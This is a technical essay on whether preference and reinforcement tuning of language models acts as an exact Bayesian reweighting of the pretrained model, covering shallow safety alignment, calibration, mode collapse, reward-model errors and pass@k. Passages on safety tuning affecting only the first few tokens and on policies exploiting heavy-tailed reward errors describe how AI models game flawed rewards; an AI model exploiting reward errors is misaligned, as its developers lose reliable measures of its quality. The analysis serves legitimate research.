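A failure would still need interpreting, because training might have stopped early or the network might be unable to represent the optimum. The classes could also be wrong, as pass and fail would be if a learned reward model scored style as well as correctness. But the experimenter shouldn't keep splitting classes until the test passes, because the test can't fail once each class contains only one response.

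No published study appears to have run this test. The nearest evidence comes from work on shallow safety training, token-level shifts and calibration.

### The same opening, before and after tuning

If tuning changed only the probabilities of the first few tokens, it would be an exact Jeffrey update on classes of responses that start with the same few tokens.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) came close to checking this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, using models that are now old. They gave 330 harmful requests to pretrained and safety-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and used GPT-4 to measure how often the answers were harmful. They then forced every answer to start with a refusal.

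| Opening | Llama-2 pretrained | Llama-2 tuned | Gemma pretrained | Gemma tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None forced | 68.6% | 0% | 85.4% | 2.1% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 0% | 14.1% | 0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |

The pretrained models behaved almost as safely as the tuned ones when given the longest opening. Qi and colleagues also found that the divergence between the two versions on harmful answers was much higher at the first few tokens than later. This is roughly what rigidity requires, although the pretrained models were still clearly less safe than the tuned ones when given shorter openings.

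The measure is coarse because two models can both refuse in different ways. The tuned Gemma began 96.7 per cent of its answers with "I am unable". If the pretrained model's refusals were more varied, tuning changed the proportions among them, but the study doesn't give the pretrained figure. The tuned models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

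### Token-level shifts

Given the text so far, the exact tilt multiplies the probability of each candidate next token by V, the expected value of exp(r/β) if the pretrained model wrote the rest of the response after that token. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For a pass/fail reward and a β of about 0.36, V is 1 plus 15 times the chance of passing. A token that leaves a 50 per cent chance of passing has a V of 8.5, and one that leaves a 10 per cent chance has a V of 2.5, so the first token's probability rises by a factor of 3.4 relative to the second's. Where the plausible candidates leave the same chance of passing, their relative probabilities don't change. We should therefore expect the probabilities of most tokens in a response to change very little.

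*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports this pattern. It compares the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics, along responses that the trained versions wrote to competition problems. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83 per cent of token positions for a version trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98 per cent for SimpleRL, a more constrained version. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

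The few changed tokens had a large effect on accuracy. When the team let the pretrained model write but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of the pretrained model's choices into the trained model's responses brought accuracy back down.

Even sparse shifts can imply an extremely improbable conditioning event. If 2 per cent of the positions in a 1,000-token response change, and each adds 2.5 nats to the log ratio, the total is again 50 nats.

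The optimisation view also predicts sparse shifts, since changing tokens that don't affect success gains little reward. To separate the accounts, the Qwen team would have needed to estimate V by sampling continuations from the pretrained model and compare it with the shift at each position, which they didn't do. The size of the shifts could also provide a test. With a pass/fail reward, V lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so the exact tilt can't change the odds between two next tokens by more than a factor of exp(1/β), and a larger shift would refute the claim that training produced the exact tilt. DAPO sometimes overrode even confident predictions of the pretrained model, but its objective has no β, so this limit doesn't apply.

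In other comparisons, too, reinforcement learning moved the model less than supervised training did. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found consistently lower KL divergence from the original after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared token ranks instead. After what appears to be supervised fine-tuning, the trained model's chosen token was also the original's first choice at 78.9 per cent of positions and had clearly shifted in rank at 5.5 per cent. The paper describes the changes under GRPO as more selective. However, ranks are a poor test of rigidity, because a token whose probability rises from 0.6 to 0.99 is ranked first both times.

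### Calibration before and after tuning

A model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. Calibration bears on rigidity because the class could be defined by the form of an answer. If tuning conditioned only on "the reply is a short, direct answer", rival answers to a factual question would keep their relative probabilities, and the relative confidence each deserves would not change either.

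In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five pretrained models with their tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

| Model | Calibration error before | After | Confident errors before | After |
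|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

The tuned models were also less accurate, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

Part of the change comes from the prompt. The pretrained models' prompts contained worked examples, while the tuned models' prompts used their usual chat format. In a separate comparison on three models, Huang and colleagues gave the tuned versions the same bare prompts as the pretrained ones. Confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained version to 864 in the tuned version for Mistral-7B, from 18 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 92 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. With the chat format, the tuned models had made 1,630, 637 and 924. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the overconfidence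 to the weights, but by these counts the bare prompts removed between 49 and 85 per cent of the increase. On identical prompts, the tuned models still made four to fourteen times as many confident errors as the pretrained ones, which is hard to reconcile with conditioning on form alone.

It doesn't refute the exact tilt, since rewards usually depend on content too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an overview, notes that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves, and that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. That scoring rule allows a sharper test. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, answers wrongly with probability 0.5, and says "I don't know" with probability 0.4. If only correct answers earn a reward, and the factor is again 16, the exact tilt changes these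 probabilities to 0.64, 0.20 and 0.16. Wrong answers and "I don't know" earn the same reward, so the ratio between them stays at five to four.

If nothing in a network distinguishes its right guesses from its wrong ones, tuning can change only how often it guesses. Under the same reward and penalty, its best policy gives a correct answer with probability 0.12, a wrong answer with probability 0.59, and an admission of ignorance with probability 0.30. Wrong answers are now twice as common as admissions of ignorance, though the reward never favoured them. Counting wrong answers and admissions of ignorance before and after tuning would show which case a real model is closer to.

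Paraphrasing questions is another way to test the conditioning description, because a changed belief about an answer should hold however the question is worded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the pretrained Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording.

Most of these comparisons cover all of post-training, but Huang and colleagues also varied the preference stage alone. They trained Mistral-7B with direct preference optimisation for several passes over the data, with and without a cap on how far training could push the chosen response ahead of the rejected one. The cap reduced confident errors by up to 35.3 per cent. A Bayesian could say that the uncapped run counted the same evidence more than once.

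## What the exact update keeps from pretraining and what it loses

Real training often misses the exact optimum, partly because common ways of estimating the KL penalty bias its gradient, as Shah and colleagues found. If training does reach the optimum, the result depends only on the pretrained model's probabilities, the rewards and β. A developer could therefore work out in advance what the update will preserve, which is less than the phrase "minimum divergence" suggests.

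### Zeros, ties and log odds

The optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. When we compare two responses to the same prompt, the rescaling cancels:

log [π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build their analysis of tuning on this equation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Two responses with equal rewards keep their pretrained odds relative to each other at every β. For any other pair, the log odds shift by the reward gap divided by β, regardless of the other possible responses. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero because the update only multiplies its probability by a finite factor.

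Positive probabilities also stay positive. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) notes that if all rewards lie between −B and B, every density ratio lies between exp(−2B/β) and exp(2B/β). *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from a similar result that the penalty prevents collapse, since the policy can never become deterministic. But a guarantee of positive probability is weak. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, the update can make a response 485 million times less likely relative to another, and it may then never appear in practice.

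As with personas, the update multiplies the odds between two kinds of response by the ratio of their average values of exp(r/β) under the pretrained model.

### How much reward a rare response needs

Suppose a common response starts out k times as probable as a rare one. By the equation above, the rare response becomes more probable than the common one if its reward is higher by more than β log k. The table gives this threshold for several values of k and β.

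| Prior odds against the rare response | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 3.45 | 0.35 | 0.007 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 0.014 |
| 10¹² to 1 | 13.82 | 1.38 | 0.028 |

Squaring the odds against a response only doubles the reward lead it needs to overcome them, so when β is small, a rare response can overtake a common one with a small lead. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers now mostly use a small fixed β, and that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term. GX-Chen and colleagues treat 0.001 as a common setting, and at that value a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7 × 10⁴³.

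They also tested the condition in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. The more common region had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two should tie at a β of 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the optimum favoured the common region at a β of 0.15 and the rare one at a β of 0.10.

With a pass/fail reward, the lead in reward can't exceed 1. At a β of 0.05, a passing response can therefore overtake a failing one only if the prior odds against it are below 485 million to 1. Two long responses often differ in probability by more than that. If their log-probabilities are 50 nats apart, the less likely one needs a lead of more than 2.5 to overtake the other. But a strategy for solving a problem can be worded in a huge number of ways, so its total probability is usually more useful than the probability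 of any single response.

### Whether the penalty prevents collapse

If no two answers earn the same reward, rigidity preserves none of the odds from pretraining. In the Paris example, suppose that A1 still earns 1 but A2, the shorter and rarer acceptable answer, earns 1.5. At β = 0.1, the odds of A2 against A1 go from 1:3 to about 49:1, because exp(5) is about 148. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.5 means that judges prefer A2 only 62 per cent of the time, so a mild preference for brevity has almost eliminated a correct answer.

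Korbak and colleagues hold that the KL term prevents distribution collapse, while GX-Chen and colleagues hold that the penalised objective often produces it, but they judge collapse by different standards. Korbak and colleagues mean a policy that produces only its highest-scoring responses, which no positive β allows when rewards are bounded and differ. GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all high-reward responses end up with high probability. The optimum often fails that test, either because a small β magnifies small differences in reward or because tied responses keep very unequal prior odds, which lowering β can't change.

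Strong evidence should narrow a Bayesian posterior, but the evidence in the Paris example is weak. At β = 1, the same lead multiplies the odds by only 1.65, which is what a 62 per cent preference supports. The remaining factor of 90 comes from the developer's choice of β.

In their simplest experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They tried several values of β and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the pretrained model already favoured.

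The equation predicts a milder result, in which the two numbers keep their pretraining odds because they earn the same reward, and no run settles on 2. The runs that did settle on 2 had missed the exact optimum. This seems more likely to come from the ordinary gradient's tendency to reinforce whichever response is ahead than from the objective itself.

Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Among the sampled responses that score above a threshold, it picks the one that the pretrained model considers most probable, z, as an anchor. Every response y above the threshold then gets the reward

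r(z) + β log [π_ref(z) / π_ref(y)].

The bonus exactly cancels the prior odds, so all these responses are equally probable at the optimum. In the original Paris example, both acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and β is about 0.36, so MARA raises A2's reward to 1.40. A1 and A2 then each get a probability of 0.43, instead of 0.60 and 0.20.

On the random-number task, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The results for open-ended chat are less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues counted how many functionally distinct answers Qwen3-1.7B gave to each prompt. The average count was 4.01 before tuning, 3.96 and 3.88 after two standard algorithms, 4.14 after MARA with the usual penalty, and 4.62 after MARA with the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π). The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the 4.62 stands out. Ordinary tuning had hardly reduced this kind of diversity. A second measure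 of diversity, based on meaning, fell by similar amounts with and without MARA.

MARA is designed to break rigidity. A developer who wants to discard the pretrained odds among good answers can choose a reward that makes the exact tilt remove them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same method to make the tilt reproduce a chosen mixture of two bell curves. Setting each output's reward to β log (target probability / reference probability) works for any target that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference. Whether any particular pretrained odds survive therefore depends on the reward, and the penalty doesn't guarantee it.

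### Minority preferences

Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer apples to oranges, and that the pretrained model suggests apples four times as often as oranges. A perfect reward model captures the people's odds of 7:3. At β = 1, the odds at the exact optimum are the product of these two sets of odds, 28:3, so the tuned model suggests apples 90 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, it suggests oranges about once in 19,000 times.

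*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this an algorithmic bias and its extreme form preference collapse. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove it, since the reward model is already perfect. Whether it is a bias depends on the purpose of tuning. If tuning is belief revision, and people's votes are evidence about which suggestion is better, a Bayesian should multiply the prior odds by that evidence and would endorse 28:3 at β = 1. A developer who wants the model to reflect the public's tastes should aim for 7:3 and ignore what the pretrained model favoured.

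Xiao and colleagues then ask which penalty would make the optimum match the people's proportions, so that each response has a probability proportional to exp(r). Such a penalty must satisfy a differential equation. Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only solution is an entropy bonus, −log π, with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model.

Using this bonus directly ruined one of the models, OPT-1.3B. Its responses no longer read like human writing, and its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard tuning. Xiao and colleagues suspect that there are so many meaningless strings, and the reward model is so unreliable on them, that together they receive a lot of probability. In standard tuning, the pretrained model keeps such strings rare.

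Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the reference model, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model's preferences over pairs of responses and the reward model's. The new method reduced it from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which still leaves a considerable mismatch.

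They also report that preference collapse occurs in practice. When they sampled two responses to a prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suggest that differences in length are partly responsible, since longer strings are generally less probable. That explanation weakens the evidence about minority opinions. An opinion that people can express in thousands of ways may be common even if each wording is rare, so the test would need to add up the probabilities of all the wordings.

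### Collapse onto one outcome

Many tasks have several equally good outcomes, such as different molecules that bind to the same target. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue that maximising expected reward makes a policy collapse onto a few of them. In their model, if one outcome starts slightly more probable than others with the same reward, the gap widens, much as Barzdukas and colleagues proved for tied characters.

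Sinha and colleagues' claim that the collapse is independent of regularisation and the optimisation algorithm is too strong for tied outcomes. The natural gradient preserves the relative probabilities of these outcomes, and with a KL penalty even the ordinary gradient has an end point where they have their original odds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty opposes the collapse, but say it needs careful tuning.

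To fix this, they divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, estimated from how often it appears in a group of samples. This cancels the advantage of being common, so probabilities proportional to reward become a stable state. If A1 earns 1, A2 earns 1.5 and the unacceptable answers earn 0, A1 and A2 would end up with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of odds of 49:1.

The test used a grid with several equally rewarding regions. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version found all four and came about nine times closer to the target distribution. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, with a distance of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the corrected version and 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ for GRPO.

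Making probabilities proportional to reward requires a meaningful zero, and rewards fitted to comparisons don't have one. Adding 10 to every reward in the Paris example wouldn't change the probabilities under the exponential tilt, but under the new rule all four answers would end up with probabilities between 0.23 and 0.28. The new rule therefore suits tasks with checkable answers better than it suits learned preferences.

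### Tuning with other divergences

A developer can also replace the KL penalty with another f-divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give the general condition for the optimum, which they credit to earlier work by Wang and colleagues:

r(y) = β f′(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + λ,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The condition holds wherever the optimum gives positive probability. The density ratio still depends only on the reward, so responses with equal rewards keep their odds under all the common choices of f. With a pass/fail reward, the update is a Jeffrey update whichever divergence the developer uses, as the theorem on partitions would suggest. On a single prompt, changing the divergence then does nothing that changing β couldn't.

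The choice of penalty matters when rewards are graded, because the density ratio rises exponentially with reward under the KL penalty but only linearly under chi-square. The table uses the earlier case in which A1 earns 1, A2 earns 1.5 and the unacceptable answers earn 0. For each penalty, β is set so that the acceptable answers have a total probability of 0.80.

| Penalty | β | A1 | A2 | Unacceptable answers |
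|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Chi-square | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

If A1 and A2 had earned the same reward, every row would have shown 0.60 and 0.20.

The penalty in the last row concentrates probability the most. This may surprise readers of the machine-learning literature, where it is called the forward KL and is often expected to spread probability widely. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that, under this penalty, if the best strategy leads every other by at least Δ, the others together keep at most β/Δ of the probability, however rare the best strategy was at the start. With a lead of 0.5 and a β of 0.01, they keep at most 2 per cent.

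GX-Chen and colleagues add that under this penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), the tuned model can even give positive probability to responses that have zero probability under the reference model, provided they earn the highest reward. The penalty averages only over responses that the reference model produces, so it doesn't penalise the others individually.

A separate dispute concerns the divergence between the policy and its target, not the penalty. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the loss of diversity on reinforcement learning minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which tends to concentrate the policy on some high-probability regions of the target and neglect others. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds a second training term that matches the policy to a target distribution over each group of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues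 reply that a sufficiently flexible model reaches the same target whichever direction of the KL divergence it minimises, so the target needs to change.

One common observation favours Kruszewski and colleagues, or at least suggests that training is at fault. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how training on checkable answers often improves a model's accuracy on a single attempt but makes it less likely to succeed at least once in several attempts. The exact tilt can't cause that decline on any prompt, because it multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), which raises the chance of success for any number of attempts. *SAGE* (2026) lists "low-density suppression" among the effects of the exact tilt, but with a pass/fail reward the tilt raises the probability of rare and common correct responses by the same factor. A rare correct response therefore becomes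 more probable than before, though it stays rare relative to other correct responses.

### Errors in the reward model

The exact tilt magnifies errors in the reward as much as real differences. If a reward model scores a response 0.3 too high, the error multiplies the response's odds by 20 at β = 0.1 and by 403 at β = 0.05.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the danger with four possible responses. A safe one has a probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. Two are rare, one excellent with a reward of 1 and the other worthless. The fourth is common and also worthless. If each rare response has a probability of 1 in 2,000 and the developer collects 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14 per cent chance that neither rare response appears in them. The developer then can't tell from the data which of the two is excellent, and the reward model may choose wrongly.

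If the reward model mistakenly scores the worthless rare response 0.5 above the safe one, the exact tilt at β = 0.05 gives the worthless response a probability of 96 per cent, and the expected true reward falls from 0.25 to 0.02. The odds against the worthless response were 1,000 to 1, so under the overtaking condition it needed a lead of only 0.35.

Their alternative, chi-squared preference optimisation, penalises the sum of the chi-square and KL divergences. The KL term stops the chi-square term from setting any probability to zero. In code, the method changes direct preference optimisation slightly, replacing the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no density ratio can exceed roughly 1 + R/β, whereas the limit under the KL penalty alone is exp(R/β). With the same mistaken rewards and the same β, the safe response gets about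 99 per cent of the probability and the worthless one about half of 1 per cent.

A larger β would also have helped the ordinary tilt, which gives the safe response 94 per cent probability at β = 0.15. But Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which no value of β works. They prefer the chi-square divergence on statistical grounds. Comparisons sampled from the reference model show how accurate the reward model is on that model's responses, and the chi-square divergence limits how much less accurate it can be on the tuned model's responses.

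This protection also holds back rare responses that are truly excellent, because the penalty limits them in the same way as rare responses that the reward model has overrated. At β = 0.05, a one-in-a-million response with the highest possible reward could rise to only about 21 in a million, whereas under the KL penalty it could become the most probable response.

Errors in the reward can also be so extreme that the KL penalty stops restraining the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high measured reward while being no better than the pretrained model. If the errors are instead light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much rarer, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true quality.

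Suppose the pretrained model has probability 1/M² of producing a response whose measured reward is above M, and that these extreme scores are pure error. A new policy produces such responses slightly more often and otherwise behaves as before.

| M | Probability before | Probability after | Measured reward gained | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | at least 100 | 0.13 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | at least 1,000 | 0.020 |
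| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | at least 10,000 | 0.0027 |

The measured reward grows without limit while the divergence shrinks toward zero. In the last row, the policy differs from the pretrained model on one response in 10,000, so its true quality has hardly changed. Raising an event's probability from p to ε adds about ε log(ε/p) to the divergence, and here the logarithm grows much more slowly than M. If the errors were normally distributed, log(1/p) would grow like the square of M, and the divergence penalty would soon exceed the reward gained from extreme scores. In the heavy-tailed case Z is infinite, so the objective has no maximum at any β.

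An upper limit on the reward rules this out. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that when rewards lie between 0 and R, the gain in expected reward is at most R × √(KL/2). If R is 1, the divergence in the last row of the table allows a gain of at most 0.04. If R is 10,000, the same divergence allows a gain of several hundred, so the limit has to be low. Even a low limit does not prevent errors that stay below it, like the one in the four-response example.

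Kwa and colleagues searched existing reward models for extreme scores and found their tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future reward sources may differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

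## Whether tuned models do what the pretrained model could not

A softmax gives every token some probability, so the pretrained model could in principle produce any finite text. The exact update can't raise a probability of zero, but that doesn't help us test whether tuning selects dispositions or installs them. If installing a disposition required the tuned model to do something to which the pretrained model gave zero probability, no training method would ever have installed one.

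### Reach within a budget

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a more practical standard. It defines a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours the model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Post-training elicits a capability if it makes a behaviour in this set more reliable, and creates one if it changes the set.

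| Regime | What the pretrained model does | What it takes to get the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Produces the behaviour readily | A few ordinary samples |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely | Many samples and a way to recognise success |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Loses its way before it succeeds, because success needs a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps |
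| Unsupported | Offers nothing to build on | New data or further pretraining |

Whether a pretrained model appears unable to do something depends on how many samples the tester draws and on the decoding settings. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs about 3/p samples, where p is the probability of the behaviour in each sample. That means 300 samples for a one-in-a-hundred behaviour and three million for a one-in-a-million behaviour, which is impractical for a user but feasible for a large developer. Many experiments use top-p sampling at 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each position, so a solution that needs one of those tokens will never appear, however many samples the tester draws.

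Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on all this. They also describe the boundary as a singularity, where the pretrained probability approaches zero and the log density ratio diverges. But the log ratio grows slowly as that probability falls. Making a one-in-a-trillion response nearly certain takes a log ratio of only about 28 nats, with no abrupt change along the way.

Whether tuning elicits behavior or creates it is also a separate question from whether tuning is conditioning. Strong evidence can make a Bayesian nearly certain of a hypothesis she first gave a one-in-a-trillion chance. A tuned model could therefore be an exact conditional of the pretrained model and still do things that nobody could in practice have sampled from the pretrained model.

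### How to read crossing curves

Researchers usually measure reach by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Pass@k can be estimated for each problem by drawing n samples, counting the c that pass, and computing the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over a benchmark equals ordinary accuracy when k = 1 and rises with k toward the share of problems the model can solve at all.

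In many studies the trained model's curve starts higher, but the original model's curve overtakes it as k grows. A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.997 |
| After training, with curves that cross | 0.90 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
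| After the exact tilt | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Training in the second row made the model reliable on A but nearly useless on B. Researchers interpret such a crossing as reweighting, because the original model could already solve everything the trained model solves. That inference is reasonable, but the exact tilt would have raised B as well, since here it multiplies the odds of success on both problems by 21. A crossing therefore suggests both that the abilities came from pretraining and that training did something other than condition the model on success.

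### Where the original models catch up

Most later work responds to an experiment by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared four pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, rewarding only correct final answers. Both versions got the same prompts, without worked examples. On all the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the pretrained models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On one of these benchmarks, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Coding and visual problems gave similar curves, although the starting models there had already received some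 tuning.

Yue and colleagues also tracked one of their own training runs. Single-attempt success (pass@1) on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. The run had no KL penalty, so a perfect optimiser would have learned to solve on its first attempt every training problem that the starting model could solve at all. They measure the shortfall from this ideal as the starting model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. On held-out problems, it was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six algorithms they tried. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, so in practice the penalty did not preserve rare solutions.

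Replications from 2026 found the same, on less evidence. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. If the test had 30 problems, the drop was from 20 solved to 19. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved after training but got wrong before it when always choosing the most probable next token. With sampling, the untrained model solved 23.5 per cent of them in one attempt, 91 per cent within 16 and all 29 within 64. The solutions were clearly in its accessible support, and most were not far into the tail.

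### Lucky answers and typical-looking text

A checker that looks only at the final answer also passes wrong arguments that reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time, and within 8,192 attempts almost always.

Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. On the GSM8K benchmark, the pretrained model had 25 questions that it solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and it gave at least one sound argument for 24 of them. The trained model did so for 23 out of 25. On the AIME, the pretrained model gave a sound argument for five of six questions, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Results on code are further evidence against guessing,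 since a program is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests by luck. So guessing doesn't explain the crossings at a few hundred samples, but these checks provide little evidence about budgets in the thousands.

They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. On two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the pretrained model as the more predictable of the pretrained model's own responses. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the pretrained model's distribution. Perplexity can't support that conclusion, because it averages over tokens. In the earlier example of sparse shifts, training changed 2 per cent of the tokens in a 1,000-token response. The log ratio for the whole response was 50 nats, yet the pretrained model's perplexity on it would be only 5 per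 cent higher than the trained model's. A response can therefore have typical perplexity and still contain a combination of choices that the pretrained model would almost never make.

### Longer training and wider sampling

The early runs may have been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference model. They concluded that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, especially in subjects the original model did not know well.

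*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released models with far larger samples. Four of its authors also worked on ProRL. They recorded whether each model solved each question at least once, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,388. The ProRL model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Some of these differences are due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in n attempts on average has only a 63 per cent chance of being solved at least once in n samples. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses. Losses also exceeded gains for every other model they tested, although some of the margins were tiny.

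Results differed widely between tasks, which the totals do not show. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised single-attempt success from 12 to 96 per cent, and with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. Tail reweighting is most useful in cases like this, where it makes rare correct answers common. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent with one attempt, against 4 for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 against 40. On three other puzzles, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead at the largest budget tested.

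The losses on the AIME are harder to interpret. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of the 2024 problems and the first ProRL model 83.3 per cent, a difference of three problems out of 30. With that many attempts, a model can gain from lucky guesses just by varying its answers. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's final answers on mathematics varied much less than the starting model's, so it would have made fewer such guesses. They acknowledge that with many attempts, even rare false acceptances can affect the counts.

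Small samples during training may cause part of the real loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, break a single update into three parts. Rewarding the correct tokens in a batch and penalising the incorrect ones both increase the total probability of correct tokens. The third part affects tokens that the batch missed. When the batch's rewards are positive on balance, this part lowers the probability of all the missed tokens, including correct ones. The expected contribution of a token with probability p to this part is proportional to p²(1 − p)^N, where N is the number of samples per prompt, so it shrinks as N grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, small batches made some correct tokens less likely, and very large ones made all of them more likely.

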